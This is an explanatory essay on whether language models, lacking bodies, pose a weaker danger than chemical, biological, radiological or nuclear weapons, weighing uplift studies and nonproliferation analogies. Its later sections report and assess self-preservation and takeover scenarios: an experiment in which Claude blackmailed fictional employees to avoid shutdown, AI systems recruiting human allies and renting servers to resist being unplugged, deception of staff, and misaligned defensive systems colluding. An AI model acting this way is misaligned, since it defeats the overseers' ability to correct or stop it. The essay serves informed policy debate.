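# Language models and physical weapons: does having no body make the risk weaker?

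## What is being compared, and what "weaker" could mean

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or commands in response to input. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. In 2023 a discussion that had until then concerned physical weapons came to include language models. A White House executive order that year called for tests of whether AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Also in 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

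Some writers conclude that language models belong to a different and weaker class of danger than physical weapons, because a model only produces text, whereas a warhead destroys a city and a pathogen makes people ill. Others answer that text can guide what a person does, and that a great many machines now accept commands over the internet. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "weaker" has several meanings and "model" can refer to anything from a chat window to a system that runs software unattended.

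### Models, agents and bodies

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The finished weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy. If the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model, it is called an open-weight model. To answer a question, the model computes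 which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A language model on its own does nothing between questions. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps using software tools such as a browser or a command line. The difference is mostly in the software around the model, which developers call scaffolding. The model writes a command, say to open a web page. The scaffolding executes the command and returns the contents of the page as new input, and the model writes the next command. The model still produces only text, but the scaffolding carries out its commands without waiting for a person to read them.

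A model without a body lacks embodiment, meaning direct control of a physical body or machine that can move or change things in the world. Chatbots and most agents lack it. But whether a model has it depends on what people connect the model to, and some developers have begun connecting models to robots. Bengio and colleagues include robotics systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, among the types of general-purpose AI. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they also list useful robotic work, such as household chores, among the things most experts agree these systems cannot do.

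### The weapons on the other side of the comparison

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. These weapons differ enough that a language model that looks harmless compared with a hydrogen bomb may look less so compared with a canister of poison gas. Chemical weapons poison people with toxic substances, and the harm spreads only as far as the substance does. Biological weapons use a toxin or a pathogen such as a virus or bacterium. A contagious pathogen can pass from its first victims to people far away, so a small quantity can start a very large harm, though handling it takes laboratory skill. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, including kinds that hospitals and industry use, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that few states have had the means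 to enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel on an industrial scale. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for testing its own models, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI rates biological threats as potentially more severe than chemical ones. It puts nuclear and radiological threats in a separate category for further research, on which it would consult the US government.

### From text to physical effect

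A model's text can lead to physical changes in three ways. The simplest is to inform or advise a person, who then takes the physical action. For example, someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip and catches the train it recommends.

An agent can also act through a computer that already controls something physical. Suppose a householder has linked an assistant to the heating and asks for a warmer bedroom. The assistant sends a command to the thermostat, and the boiler fires. The assistant needs no robot arm because a computer already controlled the boiler. Much the same is true of electronic locks, pumps and factory lines.

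The remaining route is to get people or machines to do a task. Bengio and colleagues mention Manus, an agent that can make purchases online. When such an agent orders a bag of flour, a warehouse worker packs it and a courier delivers it, and neither needs to know that software placed the order.

The line between commanding a computer and enlisting a machine is blurred, since a laboratory robot is itself a computer with moving parts. A workable test is whether the agent alters a process already running, as with the boiler, or starts a new piece of work, as with the flour. The routes also differ in how much chance a person has to refuse. The traveller can reject a bad itinerary, while the boiler carries out the command without anyone having to act on it. The courier could refuse a suspicious parcel but sees only a small part of what is going on.

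### Less dangerous, different in kind, differently treated

A person who objects to comparing language models with weapons may mean that models are less dangerous, that they are a different kind of thing, or that law and policy should treat them differently. People shift from one claim to another, but existing weapons show that each can be true while the other two are false.

One thing can be less dangerous than another without differing in kind or treatment. Sulfur mustard is less deadly than the nerve agent sarin, but both are toxic chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans both and lists them on the same schedule. The smallpox virus and a hydrogen bomb are very different in kind, but it is hard to say which is less dangerous, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put either in orbit as a weapon. Treatment can also differ when the objects are the same. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation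 Treaty allows France to keep a nuclear warhead but forbids Brazil to acquire an identical one that would do the same damage.

Writers on AI combine the claims in different ways. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI is a different kind of thing, a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all", and so the controls built for nuclear weapons do not fit it. Klyman and Piliero also want different controls, but they count catastrophic risk among the things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common. Their reason is that a shipment of reactors or centrifuges is easier to notice than a copied file. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, likewise rejects nonproliferation but still treats misuse as a risk to manage. *Today's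 AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, yet calls the need for policy urgent.

A difference in kind also does not rule out borrowing from the rules for weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She found that much of this borrowing did not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Some authors used the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, and some learned from it what would fail. So even if everyone accepted that a model is not a weapon, that would not settle how much harm models could lead to or which rules suit them.

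### Senses of "weaker"

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. By that definition, one danger can be weaker than another in at least two ways, because the harm is less likely or because it is less severe.

The first meaning of "weaker" is less harm per use. By this measure the difference is very large, since almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, mostly for work and learning, while one detonation of a nuclear weapon can kill tens of thousands. But these uses are hard to compare, because a detonation is the last event in a long programme of work and a chatbot's reply is one small event among billions. An agent may issue hundreds of commands in a single task. Averaging harm over every use would make almost any general-purpose tool, such as the telephone, look safe.

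"Weaker" could also mean that harm is less likely, which is separate from how severe the harm would be. Nuclear weapons are extremely destructive but very rarely used, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Something that does far less damage each time could still do damage much more often.

Then there is the size of a contribution to harm that others carry out. If a person commits an attack with help from a model, the person does the harm, and what matters about the model is how much difference the help made. Some invented numbers show how this can come apart from harm per use. Say that without language models there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 10 deaths a year. If help from models raises the chance to 2 in 1,000, the expected loss becomes 20, and the models account for half of it although no model has released anything.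 In general, write p₀ and s₀ for the probability and severity of an attack without models, and p₁ and s₁ for the same quantities with them. The contribution is then

p₁s₁ − p₀s₀.

This expression includes the weapon's severity, so a small increase in the probability of a very destructive weapon can outweigh a large increase in the probability of a minor one. If the model's advice changes neither probability nor severity, its contribution is zero, however fluent the advice is.

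OpenAI makes a similar division in its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to novices, people with only basic technical training, in creating known threats. OpenAI expects this to make familiar kinds of attack more frequent, which is a change in probability. A model can reach the "Critical" level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the main worry there is severity, because such a threat could cause millions of deaths.

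Horowitz and Kahn respond to the point about contribution by observing that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison is fair in that many useful things contribute a little to terrible ones. But it doesn't show how much a model contributes, and a model takes very little time to copy, while a physicist takes years to train.

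Having no body matters more for some of these senses of "weaker" than for others. Almost by definition, a program without a body does no physical harm by itself, so each use is harmless unless a person or machine acts on the output. This doesn't mean that harm is unlikely or that the model's part in it is small, which are questions of fact.

### Uplift and baseline

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The baseline is the tools the person would have anyway, usually internet search. A chatbot that repeats something from the first page of search results may therefore sound alarming but provide no uplift.

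Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where H is how well people perform a task with ordinary tools and HAI is how well they perform it with a model. A value of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If people could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues read that as a flag for a novel capability, which deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio is easy to grasp but can mislead when read alone. A rise from 1 success in 100 attempts to 5 gives the same value as a rise from 20 to 100, and a rise from none to 1 in 10,000 gives infinity. It needs the plain success rates beside it.

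*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, used it to mean the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement from one version of a model to the next. A reported figure for uplift therefore means little unless the reader knows who used the model, for what task, and what they would have used instead.

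*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, describes the usual comparison group as people with basic internet access but no AI assistance. That condition has become harder to ensure, because search engines now include AI and participants can consult a chatbot after hours. If the comparison group gets some of the help that the study is trying to isolate, the measured uplift will tend to be too small.

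The date of the baseline also matters. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues define a related idea, marginal risk, as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 30% can with the models already in circulation, and 33% can with a new one. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by a tenth compared with existing models. If each developer used the recent baseline, each could truthfully report a small increase while the success rate kept climbing.

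Uplift also depends on who uses the model. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain less than amateurs in relative terms, because states start from a high level, though even a modest gain could matter more when the user is an organisation with specialists and laboratories. They also conclude that uplift so far appears mainly in digital tasks, and that physical laboratory work is still a substantial barrier.

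All these measures compare people with people, so they suit cases where a model advises someone better than cases where an agent works alone. OpenAI's "Critical" level also covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could make a biological threat without human intervention. A trial with two groups of volunteers would not reveal that ability. Partly for this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every study include a third arm in which the AI system attempts the task by itself.

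## The case that a digital system is a different and lesser kind of danger

In 2023, most people who compared AI with nuclear weapons wanted more control over AI. Elon Musk rated AI a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. The case against the comparison developed largely in reply, with different writers contributing different parts. Its strongest version follows.

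1. A weapon releases energy, or toxic or infectious matter. A model only emits information.
2. Information does no physical harm until someone acts on it, so a human being must first choose to act.
3. Anyone who makes that choice still has to obtain materials, build the weapon and deliver it, and this physical work remains hard.
4. The model runs on hardware that people own, supply with power and can switch off.

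Therefore a model is a different kind of danger from a weapon, and a lesser one.

The premises support the claim that a digital system is a different kind of danger more strongly than the claim that it is a lesser one. If a model emits only information, it is a different kind of thing from a bomb. But it is a lesser danger only if the need for a person to choose to act, the physical work required, and the ability to switch the model off greatly reduce the risk. Whether they do is partly a matter of evidence.

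### Information and matter

Unlike an explosion, a page of text does nothing to a person who ignores it. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's) a "non-kinetic" innovation, meaning one that works without physical force. She expects it to follow the same path as other non-kinetic technologies in international security.

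The premise that a language model produces only information is hard to dispute. But an order to launch a missile is also only information, and it is dangerous because of what receives it. People who hold the premise can accept this. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that the link between a system's properties and its effects is tenuous and depends greatly on the environment that people design for the system. On that view, the danger of a launch order lies in the missile and in the rules about who may fire it, so the safeguards belong there too. This reply works well for missiles, whose owners have thought hard about false orders, but less well for equipment that people put online without expecting hostile commands.

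Nuclear weapons can also cause harm beyond the blast. The CISAC commentary likens AI to nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, because both harms would spread through uncertain chains of effects in global systems. Its present-day examples for AI are disinformation and political polarisation. Someone who accepts this comparison can agree that AI is nothing like a detonation and still expect serious harm from it.

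### Three differences from nuclear technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argue against modeling AI policy on nuclear policy in their June 2025 AI Frontiers essay.

One difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI is more general. The most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in nearly every sector, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the most common ones to be commercial, or military uses other than weapons, such as decision-support tools. As part of this argument, they compare AI with physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons. They take seriously the worry that models could give unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction, but in mid-2025 they were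 unsure whether this risk was real or hypothetical.

Governments don't generally restrict degrees, but they have sometimes restricted teaching when the subject and the student worried them enough. In Resolution 1737 (2006), for example, the UN Security Council called on states to prevent specialised training of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work. The comparison with degrees is still a reason not to treat a whole general-purpose technology as a weapon.

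Another difference is that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium, which its holders can keep from others. The nearest thing is the advanced chip. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia dominates their design. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this is enough to keep others out. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which can only work if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

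They also argue that AI's strategic value grows gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI, like that of engines or electricity, depends on how well it performs. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might one day give its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that a race for AI between states will resemble the race for the bomb. It has less bearing on a single attacker, because a slightly better model could let someone who was stuck at one step of a plan succeed.

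### What the missing bottleneck supports

Afina and Lewis (2023) made a similar argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House. Nuclear weapons materials give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from even tiny traces, but software leaves no such traces. They wrote that AI's intangible nature would make it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as open-source models multiplied.

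Kapoor and Narayanan reach the same view in a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They think this effort was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without. For AI, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

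These points support calling the danger different, but not calling it weaker. Taken alone, they suggest a greater danger, since inspectors cannot find a copied file by its traces and there is no essential substance for suppliers to withhold. The writers mostly avoid confusing the two claims, because they are arguing about which rules would work. The confusion arises when readers take "AI is not like nuclear weapons" to mean that AI is safer than nuclear weapons.

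Controls on plutonium and uranium have greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even if they have not stopped it. One reader of the AI Frontiers essay, who claimed to have worked on the nonproliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, commented that control over these materials was lost long ago, since nine countries now have the bomb. But nine countries in eighty years is slow compared with how software spreads.

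A better reply for defenders of the argument is that the bottleneck remains, at a later stage. A group with perfect written instructions for a nuclear weapon would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Afina and Lewis's point about detection would still apply. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument about biology, where an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to pass on in writing. The bottleneck gives the most protection when the material is rare, and less when the ingredients and equipment are ordinary commercial goods.

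A model can make an attack more likely to succeed even if the physical stage stays hard. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of working out what to do and, having done so, a 1 in 100 chance of managing it physically. The chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the first chance to 1 in 2 and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of success rises fivefold, to 5 in 1,000. But this kind of advice can never raise it above 1 in 100. A physical stage that stays hard therefore limits the risk, and it matters a great deal how low that limit is and whether models can raise it by helping with the physical work too.

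### The person who has to choose

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect language models to be of some use to bioterrorists, as they are to people in most fields. But they argue that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", because information about biological weapons is already widely available online.

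This argument mixes two claims. The first is that models give an attacker little more help than a search engine does, which trials can test. The second is that the danger comes from the terrorist, because he chose to attack and only used the model, as he might have used a search engine.

That choice matters a great deal for blame but less for risk, because someone who asks a model for help with an attack has already made it. In such a case, the need for a human decision is not a safeguard. The measure of contribution set out earlier, the change in probability times severity, has no term for who made the decision.

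American law on bomb-making instructions is based more on blame than on risk. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any such information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. This is a sensible limit on whom to punish, but instructions work equally well whether or not their author knew how they would be used. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly object that limits on which models a company may release put the burden on a toolmaker instead of the person who does the harm. This argument is about fairness and liberty, and it could be right even if the tool greatly increased the danger.

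Needing other people makes a plot less dangerous because some of them may refuse. A plot that needs a chemist, a driver and a supplier can fail if any of them loses his nerve or goes to the police. This is the best argument for the premise, but if a language model can replace the chemist as an adviser, there is one person fewer who might betray the plot. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which restores some of that protection. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider such refusals "extremely brittle". Whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud.

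Human helpers can lack context in the same way, each seeing one harmless piece of a larger plan. A person who must approve every step also offers little protection if he has stopped reading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if humans must review each AI decision, in most cases either the reviewer will become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor will replace the system. Although they trust human control, they put little weight on a human merely being present, and prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits.

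A model might also influence the choice itself. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which people lose nothing by being persuaded, or lose only a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it sees no reason why persuasion should be limited to the level of the best humans so far. This dispute about future systems is less decisive than it looks, because human swindlers already talk people into ruining themselves. A model that was only as persuasive as a competent swindler would be a serious problem if it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

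### Intelligence and power

The argument about human choice rests on a broader one, that being clever is different from being able to do things. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful by this measure, because they have better tools and more knowledge. On this view, what matters about AI is how much power people let it have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, and they would put most of the effort into preventing that step. Kapoor likewise argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even a capable system depends on human and institutional choices to have power in the real world.

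*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) had given the idea more detail. Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. Bob's power comes from his society's accumulated discoveries and means of coordination. Grace applies this to weapons too. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, a scientist of almost mythical ability, did not drastically shorten it. If a project of that size depends on so many people, we should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than one person to outdo it alone.

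She adds that power comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty as well as from intelligence, and that AI systems may have few of these other advantages. Among humans, she notes, an IQ of 130 is associated with earning roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, an advantage that falls well short of domination.

Grace guesses, however, that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with each other, which would give them much of what Bob has and Alice lacks. She also imagines people willingly handing power to systems that argue well for it. She concludes that existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something as bad, is a reasonable concern, though she cannot see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

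The AI Futures Project attacks the distinction by arguing that intelligence can be compared even if it is hard to define. It borrows a joke paper that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, and some cases are awkward, such as a very long, thin snake, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone trying to predict what Mozart and tree shrews will do needs to know that. This is a fair answer to the complaint that "intelligence" is too vague to use, but it does not show that intelligence turns into power by itself. For that, the project relies on its forecast that AI will soon improve itself to a point where such obstacles cease to matter.

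The disagreement is largely about how fast people will hand over power to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project responds with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided to adopt it, and argues that the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens. Both sets of figures are old, and they measure different things. A doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a week would count toward the 76% but add almost nothing to the share of working hours.

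The distinction between intelligence and power has a more basic limit when applied to physical weapons. Grace was answering people who fear that AI will take control of the world, but a person who wants to hurt others and asks a model for advice already has hands, money and access to shops, so the model needs no power of its own. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this in their 2026 essay, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and on resilience, the policy of strengthening society's defences.

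### The off switch

A model stops when its computers are shut down, whereas a bomb cannot be called back once it has gone off and a contagious virus keeps spreading without anyone's help. This is a real advantage, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people will use it early. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. Where events move too fast for people to react, the switch can be automatic. Regulators added circuit breakers to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

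But switching off a model only stops what it is still doing. If it has already given someone instructions, that person still has them. The operator also has to know that something is wrong before switching it off. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) points to the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, both of which came to light after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The operator may have noticed these incidents promptly, but until they were disclosed, outsiders who might have demanded a shutdown had no reason to do so.

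The robot example depends on bad behaviour appearing while the stakes are low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that testing can handle, with AI helping to detect it. The AI Futures Project agrees that outside controls are valuable while systems are close to human ability, but doubts that these controls would hold against a much more capable system, much as a good password protects against ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Studying present systems cannot settle whether the controls would hold against a more capable one.

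Operators must also be willing to turn a system off. Afina and Lewis considered catastrophic risk from AI unproven, but they warned that over-dependence on AI in critical national infrastructure could be a significant vulnerability. Turning off a chatbot annoys its users, but turning off a system that balances an electricity grid might cause some of the harm the shutdown was meant to prevent, so its operators would hesitate.

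People still run the hardware for open-weight models and can cut the power, but those people include anyone who has downloaded the model. The developer can shut down only its own copies. If the person running a copy intends harm, that same person controls the power.

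## The case that lacking a body is little protection

Many of the people responsible for the worst violence in history took no physical part in it. Writers who think that having no body does little to make AI safe usually cite such people first. *Memetic Judo #2*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects replies to the "no body" argument, credits Karl von Wendt with the example of a dictator. It argues that a dictator cannot invade another country on his own, so if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, use the example of crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

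The prisoner is the closer match to a model. He is locked in and has no legal authority over anyone, but he can do a great deal of harm if he can get messages to people outside. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar point in remarks that MIT Sloan reported. He said that systems that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

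These examples refute the claim that something needs a body to do great harm. They don't show that a language model could do what a dictator does, and people who cite them have two different situations in mind. In one, a malicious person uses the model and supplies the aim, the physical labor and the money. The model only has to supply the knowledge he lacks. In the other, a system pursues aims that nobody meant it to have, and must get everything else it needs from people who would resist if they understood what it was doing.

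A system acting on its own would need far more ability. *Memetic Judo #2* assumes one that is at least as good as human experts at nearly everything that doesn't require hands, and much faster, but it deliberately does not assume superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have superintelligence in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic. It describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. In January 2026 Amodei thought this might be only a year or two away, or considerably further.

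### What a model has in place of a government

A model starts without the followers, resources and reputation that let a dictator or an arrested crime boss act through other people. A dictator's orders work because officials, police and soldiers obey them. Some are loyal, some are afraid, and most expect everyone else to obey too. He usually spent years building this position, and it comes with ministries, barracks and a treasury. The crime boss has relatives and partners who knew him before his arrest, and people believe he can have them punished.

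Amodei gives two reasons to doubt the comparison, though he raises them to make other points. He says that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. He also says that AI companies, though some reach hundreds of millions of users, lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A model acting without its company's consent would have even less of both.

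The usual reply is that a model could get people to help without having any authority of its own. *Memetic Judo #2* lists many ways for software to get money, from stealing it to doing ordinary online work such as programming or customer service. The model could then pay people who never learn that software hired them.

Deception may be a better substitute, because it relies on authority that already exists. An employee who transfers funds after what sounds like a call from her manager believes she is following her company's orders, so the caller needs no authority of its own. Human fraudsters already do this. But the deception works only until the real manager finds out, whereas a dictator's officers keep obeying him even though they know who he is.

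Yudkowsky and Soares also point to users' attachment to chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, large numbers of them demanded it back, which surprised several OpenAI researchers. The model had not been trying to recruit anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart system that did try could achieve. The episode is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots, but much weaker evidence that they would follow a chatbot's orders, since complaining to a company takes almost no effort and these users were asking for something they enjoyed.

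Holden Karnofsky combines these substitutes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems winning human allies through manipulation, threats or promises of good treatment later, and getting them to rent land and servers for a base. The authorities might struggle to recognise the base because it would be in people's names. Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems could protect itself from being unplugged in a way like this.

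### How much of this is conjecture

Karnofsky calls his account of how AI systems would avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative", and he assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate against humanity. *Memetic Judo #2* describes setting up robot factories and engineering pathogens in similar terms. A system no better than a team of human experts might not manage that research in secret without many human helpers. The post also leaves open whether a large model could run on a network of hijacked home computers. Other replies to the "no body" argument go further, and some involve technologies that *Stuxnet, not Skynet* calls "magical", such as molecular machines that an AI pays people to mix from proteins.

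*Memetic Judo #2* defends its list by arguing that a reader can reject some entries as long as many others hold. This is true of alternatives, but not of stages that must all succeed. If a system has five independent ways of getting money, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If it must instead get through five stages in turn, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting through them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The ways of finding money and helpers are alternatives, and most are realistic because human criminals use them. But the system must also stay hidden, keep control of enough computers and then overcome armed states, and failing at any of these stages would stop it.

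The post also answers the objection that people could do most of these things too, and have not wiped out humanity, by arguing that very few people want to and that no human group combines so many skills with such speed and such perfect coordination. But a system could be as harmful as a physical weapon without causing extinction. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A system that caused that much harm through other people would match a real chemical attack, and it would need to complete far fewer of the stages than extinction would require.

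Amodei considers the missing body the best possible counterargument to the fear of an AI takeover. He answers it in two sentences, saying that AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. For him the key question is a separate one, whether a system would choose to take over. He rejects the theory that training must produce a drive for power, because Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text and do not pursue one narrow goal.

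Amodei worries instead that models are unpredictable. In one laboratory experiment, Anthropic told Claude that it was going to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Other developers' models often did the same. Critics say that such tests entrap the model. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only afterwards. This is a good reason to expect some bad behaviour outside the laboratory, but blackmailing someone in a short test is very different from keeping a plan secret for months.

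### Power that people hand over

A system would not have to build up a following if existing institutions acted on its advice. The AI Futures Project stresses this possibility in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. The project's forecast depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by hospitals, for example, would matter little to it. The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

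This answers the objection about dictators better than money or flattery does, because governments and armies already have the soldiers, budgets and legal authority that a model lacks. But the figures don't show that a model has gained control of any of these, since an official can use a chatbot every day without giving it command of anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on better defences. The AI Futures Project accepts that these help against some risks, but not if the defending AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It imagines American and Chinese systems, each built to guard against the other, striking a deal instead. Similarly, an intelligence agency has to worry that some of its staff are spies, however good its computer security is. In a footnote, the project allows that defence might work if only some systems were misaligned.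 Amodei argues that many could be misaligned at once, because developers across the industry use similar training methods and may build on a small number of underlying models.

The two sides also disagree about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, unlike nuclear war, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project replies that nobody has an objective figure for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. The project adds that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic too speculative to worry about, because nobody had yet proved that the coronavirus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan.

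The project is right that uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it. But its comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because everyone knows that those weapons work. Forecasters mainly disagree about whether leaders will use them, while for an AI takeover they also disagree about whether it could succeed.

### One person's motive and another's ability

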